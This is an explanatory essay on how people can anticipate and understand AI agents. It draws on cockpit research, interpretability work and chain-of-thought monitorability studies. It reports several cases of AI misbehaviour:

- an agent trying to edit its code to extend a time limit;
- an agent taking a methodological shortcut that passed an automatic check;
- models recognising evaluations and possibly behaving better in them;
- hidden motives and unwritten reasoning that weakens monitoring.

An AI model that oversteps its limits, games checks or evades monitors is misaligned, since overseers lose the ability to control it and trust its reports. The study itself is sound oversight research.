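An engineer can check part of a system's predictability without testing it on pilots. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), by Asaf Degani of NASA and the Israeli computer scientist Michael Heymann, sets out a method for checking whether a display, together with what the user has learned about the machine, gives enough information to do a task without ambiguity. A display is adequate if the user can always tell from it which of the outcomes that matter will follow an action.

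The engineer begins by listing the machine's states, the actions available to the user and the outcomes that the user needs to tell apart. For a single step, the test is then:

For any two states s and t and any action a, if display(s) = display(t), then outcome(s, a) = outcome(t, a).

Two states should look the same to the user only if every action has the same result in both. If an engineer finds even one pair that breaks this rule, the user will sometimes have to guess what an action will do.

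Suppose the shared-drive agent has a command called "Clear folder". It archives the files if the archive has room and deletes them if it does not. The display reads "Ready" in both cases. The only difference that matters to the manager is whether she can get the files back.

| State of the archive | Original display | Result of "Clear folder" | Repaired display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has room for the folder | Ready | The files move to the archive | Ready: will archive |
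| Has no room for the folder | Ready | The agent deletes the files | Ready: will delete |

The original display fails because the two states look identical, yet the same command saves the files in one and destroys them in the other. Even if the manager knew the rule perfectly, she couldn't tell which result she would get. The repaired display passes because each message now corresponds to a single result.

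A display that read "Archive 80% full" would not be enough, because the manager still could not tell whether a large folder would fit. The display has to relate the free space to the folder she has chosen. If the archive is spread over two servers and files are equally safe on both, it does not need to show which one the agent will use. Designers can therefore also use the test to decide which details to omit, which matters because pilots and plant operators already have too much to look at.

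Degani and Heymann's full method follows the machine and the user's model of it through a series of events, since checking a single step is rarely enough, and looks for three kinds of mismatch. In an error state, the user's model puts the machine in one condition while it is in another. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the user's model does not include. In an augmenting state, the user's model includes a change that the machine cannot make. The repaired display could still produce an error state if a colleague filled the archive after the manager read "will archive" and before she gave the command. The designer could avoid this by preventing the command from running if its result no longer matches the message on the screen.

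The takeoff question shows that a display can pass the test while most users still expect the wrong thing. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle overrides a pilot who pulls the levers back, and above that speed it does not. The cockpit display shows a different mode label in each case, so it passes on this point. Most of the pilots still gave the wrong answer, because they did not connect the label with what the throttle would do. An adequate display makes a correct expectation possible, but the user still has to notice the display and know what it means. The result also depends on what counts as the display. The old descent speed was not in front of the pilot who needed it, but it was available on another page of the flight computer.

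### Predictable and legible motion

A robot working beside a person can show what it is about to do by how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that predictability and legibility are different properties and can conflict, although roboticists used to assume that a robot moving in an expected way would also make its intentions clear. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Similarly, people who know someone's handwriting expect a hurried scrawl in her diary, but she writes more carefully on a form that a stranger has to read.

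Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give formulas for both. They assume that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently, and they describe efficiency by a cost C, such as the length of the path. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and each path has a score between 0 and 1:

Predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

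For legibility, the inference runs the other way, from the movement to the goal. The observer has seen the robot move from its start S to a point Q and considers each possible goal G. By Bayes' rule:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. The other term on the right is how likely this movement would be if the robot were heading for G. Computing it exactly would mean adding up every path the robot could take, so the researchers approximate it using the cheapest ones. If V(X, G) is the lowest cost of getting from a point X to G, then:

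P(path so far | G) ≈ exp(V(S, G) − C(path so far) − V(Q, G))

The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals, leaving only how much closer the robot has come to each one. The legibility of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early part, so paths that reveal the goal early score higher.

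Suppose a robot hand has to pick up one of two cups. Both are 40 centimetres ahead, one 30 centimetres to the right and the other 30 to the left, so each is 50 centimetres from the hand. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup, but the observer initially considers both cups equally likely. Every 10 centimetres of movement has a cost of 1. If the hand moves straight towards the right-hand cup, then after 10 centimetres it is 10 closer to that cup and about 2 closer to the other. The formula then gives a probability of 69% for the right-hand cup.

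If the hand first moves 10 centimetres directly to the right, it gets only about 5 centimetres closer to its target but almost 7 centimetres further from the other cup, and the probability rises to 77%. The whole path is longer, about 55 centimetres, so its predictability score is only 62% of the straight path's. The sideways movement would seem slightly odd to an observer who already knew which cup the robot was reaching for, but it would help one who did not.

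Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction on people with no experience of robots, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. To measure predictability, they told participants the goal, asked them to imagine the movement, and had them rate how well the movement in the video matched. To measure legibility, they asked participants to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. The results supported the claim that the two properties can conflict in practice as well as in theory.

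Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, had a robot exaggerate its movements to make its goal clearer, departing further and further from the expected path. People recognised the goal better up to a point, beyond which the movement confused them and they became less confident about what the robot intended. The researchers therefore limit how far the robot may stray from the efficient path. Later experiments by other groups had mixed results. In some, plain movements revealed the goal as well as exaggerated ones, depending on how human-like the robot was.

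The same conflict could arise with the shared-drive agent. The most efficient way for it to remove files is to delete each one as soon as it judges the file useless. A more legible agent might first move all the useless files into a folder called "To delete". This step frees no space, so it might puzzle a manager who already knew the plan. But it would reveal the plan to a manager who didn't know it, while she could still object.

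### Agents without a list of states

Degani and Heymann's test needs a finite list of states that an engineer can write down or a computer can search, which autopilots and archive commands can provide. These lists grow quickly, since 20 yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations, but software can check far more than a person could. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review such methods for finding unexpected interactions between people and machines. They describe formal verification as a mathematical proof about an appropriately scaled model of a system. The proof therefore holds for the real system only if the model includes everything that affects the result.

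An agent built on a language model does not come with such a list, because its next step depends on all the text it has received, including the manager's request, the names and contents of the files it has read, and the output of its tools. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a passage of only 100 tokens could take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms, too many for any computer to check.

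The method can handle a large number of states if engineers can group those that behave alike. The archive could contain any number of files, but for the manager's purposes it has two states, with room and without. Nobody knows how to group the possible texts in the same way, by whether the agent will go on to archive "Old scans" or delete it. A sentence in one of the files might change the result. Many agents also choose their words partly at random, so the same text can lead to different actions. The legibility formulas have a related weakness, because they require a known set of possible goals and a measure of what the observer regards as efficient. A table with two cups provides both, but a request to free some space leaves many possible sub-goals open.

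The test still works on the ordinary software around the agent. An engineer can list the states of the storage service, such as whether its recycle bin is on and whether another copy of a file exists, and make sure a permission prompt distinguishes between them. The manager would then know what will happen to the files if she approves a deletion, but she still might not know which folder the agent will ask to delete next.

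## Understanding how a system works and where it fails

Nobody can list all the states of an AI agent, so the person who oversees it has to work from a simplified mental model, and her understanding of the system can only be as good as that model.

### Mental models

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them. These models are often untidy. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Donald Norman described people who pressed the clear key on a pocket calculator several times when once was enough. They had used several calculators with different rules, and the extra presses meant they didn't have to remember which rule applied.

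A mental model can also be wrong and still be useful. Willett Kempton found in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986) that many Americans thought a thermostat worked like a tap, with a higher setting bringing heat faster. In most homes the furnace just runs until the room reaches the chosen temperature. People who held the tap theory still kept their houses warm, but it misled them when they wanted heat quickly.

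In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1984), David Kieras and Susan Bovair tested which parts of a mental model help people use a device. Participants learned to operate a panel of switches and lights, and some were first taught how the device behind the panel worked. Those participants learned the procedures faster, remembered them better and found more shortcuts than the others. Most of the benefit came from knowing which control sent power to which component. The general principles, and the story that the device was a weapon from *Star Trek*, added little. A study of one simple device is weak evidence about AI agents, but it suggests that overseers gain most from facts that connect what they can see or do to what the system will do.

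### Mechanism, reasons and limits

An overseer can have three kinds of knowledge about a system, and each helps with different decisions. She can know its mechanism, which is the process that turns its inputs into behaviour. She can know its goals and reasons, meaning what it is working towards and what counts for or against an action. She can know its capacities and limits, meaning which tasks it does well and when it goes wrong.

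| Kind of knowledge | What the office manager might know | What it helps her decide |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The agent reads file names and dates but not the text inside scanned images | Whether putting "contract" in the file names would protect the scans |
| Goals and reasons | It takes her request to mean freeing as much space as possible | How to word the request, and whether an odd step is a mistake or part of the plan |
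| Capacities and limits | It sorts ordinary documents well and often misjudges scans | Which folders to hand over and which to sort herself |

Knowledge of a system's limits is the most useful kind for someone deciding whether to delegate a task to it, and the EU's AI Act also requires it. But a record of past errors holds only for conditions like those in which it was collected. For example, a manager might sort scanned documents by hand because the firm's AI agent is bad at reading them. If the firm then buys software that adds readable text to its scans, a manager who knows only that the agent is bad at scans will keep sorting them by hand. One who knows that the agent failed because the scans had no readable text can see that the weakness may have gone, and try the agent on a few copies.

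The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) why people often ignore a system's mechanism and think about its goals. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its move from its circuits or program, but assuming that it wants to win and working out its best move is far quicker. This works only as long as the computer plays well. If a programming fault makes it give away its queen, only a person who knows about the fault will expect that move.

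### Predicting without understanding, and the reverse

A harbour master can read the time of high water from a tide table without knowing why there are tides. A tide table for London Bridge dates from the thirteenth century, some four hundred years before Newton explained tides by gravity. But a storm can raise the sea a metre or more above the figure in the table, and a harbour master who knows that wind and air pressure also move water will stop relying on the table sooner than one who doesn't.

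The double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is the opposite case. Its equations follow from Newton's laws and explain every swing. But when the swings are large, a small error in measuring the starting position grows roughly exponentially. Suppose it grows tenfold every second:

error after t seconds = starting error × 10ᵗ

Someone who measures the starting angle to within a thousandth of a degree could be wrong by one degree after three seconds and by 100 degrees after five. Measuring ten times as precisely would extend useful prediction by only one second.

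The equations are still useful for control. They show that the pendulum cannot rise above the height its energy allows, so a person who can't predict where it will be in ten seconds can still stand safely out of its reach. In the same way, a manager who knows that the agent's account has no permission to change the contracts folder knows that the folder is safe from the agent, even if they can't predict what it will do.

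Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report on military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability, which concerns what a system will do, from understandability, which concerns why it does it. In the report's terms, a system has technical predictability if it performs in use as well as it did in testing, and operational predictability if people can anticipate its individual actions. A drone that maps unfamiliar buildings might be as accurate as it was in trials even though its operator cannot anticipate which room it will enter next. Understandability depends on the person as well as the machine, since an engineer may understand a system that a soldier does not.

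Knowing why a system behaves as it does helps mainly with technical predictability, because an overseer can then judge whether good test results will hold in new conditions.

### The error boundary

Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave knowledge of limits a precise form in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). The error boundary of a system separates the inputs it gets right from the inputs it gets wrong. If h(x) is the system's answer to input x, then:

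f(x) = 1 if h(x) is correct, and f(x) = 0 if it is not

An overseer has only her own version of f, which is part of her mental model of the system. She relies on the system where she thinks f(x) is 1. Where she is wrong, she either accepts a bad answer or wastes effort on a case the system would have handled well.

Bansal and colleagues identified properties that make the boundary easier to learn. One is simplicity, since "wrong on scans" is easier to learn than "wrong on scans made before 2015 that have more than ten pages". Another is consistency, because people can learn little from errors that occur in only some of the cases that look alike. In their experiment, online workers judged whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. For each object, the workers could follow an AI system's recommendation or decide for themselves, and then learned whether the recommendation was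 right. The workers did better when the boundary was simple and consistent, and worse when the objects had more features to track.

A person can therefore get better results with a less accurate system. Suppose systems X and Y each sort 100 documents, and the person working with them is right 90% of the time.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when working alone | 10, all on scanned documents | 5, scattered |
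| Documents the person takes over | The 10 scans | None, because she can't tell which to take |
| Correct answers from the system | 90 | 95 |
| Correct answers from the person | 9 | 0 |
| Total correct | 99 | 95 |

Checking Y at random would not help. If the person took over ten randomly chosen documents, she would get nine right, while Y would have averaged nine and a half.

X's advantage depends on how often the person recognises its weak cases and how often she sorts them correctly. If she spots a share r of the ten faded scans and sorts a share p of those correctly, the pair gets 90 + 10rp right, which beats Y only if rp is more than 0.5. With p at 90%, she must recognise at least six of the ten. Faded scans may be hard for her too, and if she sorts only half of them correctly, the pair only matches Y, even if she spots all ten.

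A software update can make an overseer's knowledge of a system out of date. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion paper by Bansal and colleagues, showed that a more accurate version of a system can make the person and system perform worse together. Suppose a new version of X makes only six errors, three on scans and three on spreadsheets that the old version handled correctly. The person, unaware of the change, still takes over the ten scans and gets nine right. She misses the three spreadsheet errors, so the total falls from 99 to 96, although the system alone has improved from 90 to 94. The paper measures compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, here 87 out of 90. If the developer reports only accuracy, the overseer has to discover the three new errors herself.

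### How people misjudge what they understand

People often do not notice the gaps in their mental models. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how some of them worked. When the participants rated themselves again, their ratings fell. The paper calls this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was much smaller for facts such as capital cities, and for procedures and film plots, so general overconfidence does not explain it. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how the parts work, and are seldom asked to explain a device in full.

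The illusion may partly explain why far more of Wiener's pilots reported surprises than admitted to modes they did not understand. Explanations can produce it too. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues explained an AI system's individual decisions to non-technical users and left them to infer how the whole system worked. The users' sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it. An office manager could test her own understanding in the same way before starting the agent, by writing down what she expects it to do with a folder of scans and why.

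Overseers also have to guess how well a system will do tasks they have never seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed people whether a language model had answered one question correctly and asked how likely it was to answer another correctly. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. The judgements followed patterns that a computer model could learn to predict, but language models' actual abilities did not follow the same patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have trusted them with. People who see a model answer hard questions trust it with easier ones, which it may still get wrong, but they stay cautious with a weak model because its failures are obvious.

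In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux propose that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. People therefore infer too much from an AI system's success on a hard problem or its failure on an easy one. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that models did make more errors on tasks that people consider harder. But people could not avoid errors by giving the models only easy tasks, because the models were not reliable at any level of difficulty.

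All these studies used models that are now out of date. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, but their error boundary is not necessarily easier to learn. If an agent makes a mistake in one file out of a thousand, its overseer sees few examples to learn from, and those mistakes may have little in common.

### The model's own explanations

The easiest way to find out why an AI model did something is to ask it. If an agent says it deleted a folder because nobody had opened it for four years, a manager can check when the folder was last opened, but it is harder to check whether that was the agent's real reason.

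In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and compared this with the model's own explanation. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the method it had used. It had presumably learned to do sums and to describe them from different parts of its training.

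Models have some access to their own workings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) cites work in which models could sometimes report a concept that researchers had inserted into their internal activity. An overseer can't rely on an ability that works only sometimes when a wrong explanation reads just as well as a right one. She can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test whether it helps her predict what the agent does with other folders.

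### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, can show an overseer why an agent is about to do something and what it plans to do next. If an agent wrote "these scans are old, so I will delete them first", the office manager would have time to object.

A model's written reasoning is useful mainly because models have needed it to solve hard problems. They use the written steps as working memory, much as a person does sums on paper, so important parts of the process appear in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this an opportunity for AI safety, but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile. It asks developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

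A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, but almost never mentioned the pattern.

Newer AI models rely less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill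 and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays one of the measurements in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take at most about six minutes.

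A model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing out its reasoning could presumably also decide which folders to delete without writing that out. An alarming sentence in the written reasoning is still good evidence of a problem, but finding none is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons why models' written reasoning can become harder to monitor. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting ordinary text in early training, and with some changes to their architecture. Their control over written reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good results, and with training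 on text written by other models. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had welcomed the opposite finding in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning. If so, the same progress that makes models useful also makes them harder to monitor, and developers can't easily avoid this.

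They may be able to offset it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They use mutual information, which builds on the entropy H that Sheridan used:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

The last term is the uncertainty about the output that remains after reading the reasoning. For the agent that archives seven folders in ten and deletes the rest, H(output) is 0.88 bits. If its reasoning always reveals which it will do, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is the full 0.88 bits. If the agent gives the same reasoning before both actions, the mutual information is zero.

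The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and monitorability improved in all of them. The method rewards a connection between the reasoning text and the action, which should help people anticipate what the model will do. It gives less assurance that people will understand the model's reasons, because a model could truthfully say that it will delete a folder without saying why.

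This source of understanding could also disappear if models that reason entirely in their internal state replace those that reason in text. The 25 experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) disagreed about whether this will happen.

### Tools that read internal activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to compute its next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. If they succeed, an overseer would no longer have to depend on what the model writes to understand it.

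Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating activations into English. It uses three copies of a model. The first is the one that researchers want to study. The second receives an activation from the first and writes a short text about it. The third reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information from the original numbers. The score is:

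1 − (average squared rebuilding error ÷ variance of the activations)

A useless text would score 0 and a perfect one 1. The systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The translation of the model's activity at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the translation to fit "mouse" instead. They then turned the edited text back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's activity. After this change, the model often ended its line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, but it is good evidence that the translation had identified something the model was using.

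Anthropic also tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the translations suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. In ordinary conversations, the share was below 1%. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, so good test results could overstate how safe it is to leave the model unsupervised with a firm's files.

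The translations can be wrong. For example, when the model reads a passage about a historical dynasty, the translation might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Researchers can catch that error by rereading the passage, but they have no such check on a false claim about the model's reasoning. The training requires only that the third copy can rebuild the activation from the text, so the text need not be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so running it on everything an agent does would take too much computation.

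Anthropic also tried the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. AI auditors with the translations identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without them. The improvement is large, but auditors with the translations still failed at least 85% of the time, even though they knew there was something to find.

Results like these have changed what interpretability researchers aim for. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of the mechanisms inside its models. It now concentrates on catching and explaining unwanted behaviour, partly because the models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that turn internal activity into text already contribute to Anthropic's monitors, but the team does not consider the tools reliable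 enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). For now, these tools give an overseer partial evidence of a model's reasons more than an account of its mechanism.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early on studying individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1, which Cammarata attributes mainly to flaws in the model's design. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He believes that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters,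 though he presents the broader argument as a working hypothesis. If he is right, engineers could study a model's mechanism directly. They would still have to work out how its neurons combine to make an agent treat a folder of contracts as rubbish, and explain this to the office manager in terms she could use, before the agent acted.

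## How overseeing AI agents differs from operating aircraft and plants

Pilots and plant operators supervise machines built for one kind of work, and they train for years before taking charge. The office manager oversees a general-purpose agent and has not been trained to do so. Much of the research on cockpits and control rooms still applies to her, but agents differ from autopilots in ways that make them harder to anticipate or understand.

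### The agent as the main thing to track

A pilot has to track many things besides the autopilot. On the shared drive, little changes unless the agent changes it, so the manager mainly has to know what the agent is about to do.

The manager's position is easier in one respect, because she can usually pause the agent for an hour and the files will stay where they are, whereas nobody can stop an airliner in mid-air to think. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is cheap and safe, and many office tasks meet that condition. But the manager still has to recognise when to pause. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, argues that designers tend to give users pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect the knowledge needed to use them.

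### Actions without a fixed list

The Boeing 737's flight computer had many modes, but a patient pilot could in principle learn them all. An AI agent chooses, orders and revises its actions while it works, so nobody can know its whole course in advance. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this "trajectory uncertainty" in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*.

Passi and Singh describe a system that the company Sakana AI tested in 2024, which ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An autopilot cannot rewrite its own limits, so its pilot never has to consider that possibility, but people overseeing an agent can depend on a limit only if the agent has no means of changing it.

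In Passi and Singh's terms, the user delegates discretion as well as action, because the agent also judges which procedure to follow. Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks, shows how this can mislead an overseer. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group.

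That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team discovered the substitution only by reviewing how the agent had worked, and described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Anyone who judged the agent only by its answer would have believed that it had followed the laboratory's method. They could then have expected a sound result from the next group of flies, even though the fly the agent chose from that group might be unusual.

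### Behaviour that varies and changes

A conventional autopilot responds to the same settings and conditions in the same way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated tests of AI agents that operate desktop software and websites. An agent that succeeded at a task once could fail it the next time, although neither the task nor the model had changed.

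The manager therefore learns little from a single trial run. An agent that does the job correctly only six times in ten would probably pass, and even one that succeeds nine times in ten will get five independent runs in a row right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcome from consistency of trajectory, which covers both how often an agent takes each kind of action and in what order. An agent might free the same amount of space every night but take different actions, or take them in a different order. That would satisfy someone who only wants the space, but the manager could not tell from last night's run when the agent would reach "Old scans".

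Some of this variation is random and outside the manager's control, but some comes from vague requests, which she can make more specific. For example, "free some space" permits both archiving and deletion, while "archive files, delete nothing" rules out deletion. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that reliability depends partly on how people specify a task, and suggest letting agents ask about anything unclear.

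The biology team debated how much to specify in the agent's prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the form of the answer. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt used more tokens and so cost more. The supervisor also worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, which is a problem when measuring an agent's ability. Someone who only wants the job done properly wouldn't have that problem, but might spend as long writing every instruction as doing the work.

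Agents also change from one job to the next. Airlines fly with certified software, and crews normally learn about changes beforehand. Boeing, however, added an automatic system called MCAS to the 737 MAX without describing it in the pilots' manuals, and it contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Agents routinely change in ways their users may not notice. Lou and colleagues mention new models, rewritten instructions, extra tools and memories of past conversations, any of which can alter an agent's behaviour.

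### More than anyone can read

An autopilot calculates faster than a pilot can follow, but the descent it produces takes minutes, whereas an AI agent can finish acting in seconds and leave a long record. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to produce a one-line answer. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to check how they reached it.

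The delay matters because early decisions shape later ones. If the agent decides in its first minute that any folder unopened for four years is useless, hundreds of later choices may depend on that rule. By the time the manager notices an odd deletion, its cause is far back in the log. Lou and colleagues add that agents can revise their plans faster than people can follow, so even a careful overseer may be studying a plan the agent has already dropped.

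Baum and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents only by reacting to what they do has structural limits. They want people to set rules in advance, including conditions for calling the overseer back, such as a tripwire or a threshold of uncertainty. A tripwire might pause the agent before it deletes any scanned document. The manager would then have less to anticipate while the agent runs, but she would have to think of scanned documents when writing the rule.

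Cockpit displays use fixed labels that pilots can look up, whereas an AI agent explains itself in fluent sentences and answers questions. This is an advantage, since no pilot could ask the 737's flight computer what it was about to do. But an agent's explanation can be wrong without seeming so, while a blank cockpit display at least shows the pilot that information is missing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer who thought that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time and sounded very confident regardless.

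### An overseer with another job

A pilot's whole job during a flight is to fly the aircraft, and regulators test whether she can do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the overseer of an agent is usually just its user, who has to pursue her own goal while also approving actions, checking results and foreseeing side effects. They recommend that whoever reviews an agent's work should not benefit from approving it, but the office manager who wants the drive cleared before lunch benefits from every approval.

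An agent's user may also lack knowledge of the task. A plant operator knows the process even when the controller is opaque, but people often use agents for work they could not do themselves. Understanding the agent would then not be enough, because the user would not recognise a bad result.

### Systems that rarely fail

Watching a system that almost always works is as difficult with AI agents as it is with aircraft and plants. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user becomes complacent. Suppose the agent mishandles one file in 1,000 and the manager checks 50 files a day. She will find an error about once every 20 working days, and by the third week without one she will probably be checking less carefully. A more reliable agent would make checking even less rewarding, although it might reduce the total harm.

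Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention may not apply to someone monitoring an agent's log, which is full of activity that is nearly always harmless. The activity could keep their attention for longer or tire them sooner.

Bainbridge's wish that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways also applies to agents. In another of the biology team's tasks, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Some of the software counts video frames from zero and some from one. If the agent overlooks the difference, every label moves by one frame, but the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

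The lead researcher knew that a walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so he first checked the agent's work for that pattern. This check quickly exposes many mistakes, but it misses labels that are one frame out, because the legs still alternate. Passi and Singh report individual cases from a team that was deliberately testing agents, so their fieldwork shows that such errors happen but not how often.

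### Situation awareness shared with an agent

Lou and colleagues keep Endsley's three levels but argue that agents change what a person has to be aware of at each one.

| Level | With earlier AI systems | With an agent | On the shared drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Individual outputs | Signs that the agent has changed course | It has moved on from temporary files to shared folders |
| Comprehension | What an output means | How the agent has divided up the task, and whether the parts make sense together | It treats "old" as meaning "useless" |
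| Projection | A well-defined next step | Several possible courses, and how the agent will weigh competing goals | When the archive fills up, it will put free space ahead of keeping files |

They start from research on teams, whose members need compatible pictures of the task in order to coordinate. Applied to agents, the central idea is "projection congruence", the degree to which the person and the AI expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. They suggest comparing the whole range of outcomes that each expects, but they give no formula. A simple one would be:

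overlap = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the manager assigns to outcome i, and qᵢ is the probability implied by the agent's own projections. If she expects a 90% chance of archiving and a 10% chance of deletion, while the agent's projections imply 60% and 40%, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. The score could be high even if the manager and the agent disagree about goals, because they might agree about every folder until the archive is full.

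In human teams, people's expectations normally grow closer because they notice and correct mismatches. Lou and colleagues doubt that this will reliably happen with agents. The agent may move on before the person has understood the last step, and an update may make her earlier corrections obsolete. An agent that adapts to her reactions may also reinforce a mistake, since her reactions depend on what it has shown her.

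They use the term "oversight decoupling" for when a person knows the state of the task but has lost track of how the agent is making decisions. The manager might read an accurate list of cleared folders, see nothing wrong yet, and approve them all without realising that the agent now treats files as old after two years instead of four. To limit this risk, Lou and colleagues propose asking for fresh authority whenever an agent goes beyond its original task, commits resources irreversibly or hands work to another system.

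The paper is a commentary and reports no experiment. The concerns about speed and updates follow fairly directly from how agents work, but researchers would have to observe months of use to learn whether agents and users lead each other into shared mistakes.

### Supervision and teaming

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) go further in *Human control of AI systems* and argue that supervision is the wrong approach. They write mainly about defence and about foundation models, the large, broadly trained models on which today's agents run. In supervisory control, as they describe it, the person and the machine have fixed tasks, and the person steps in when something goes wrong.

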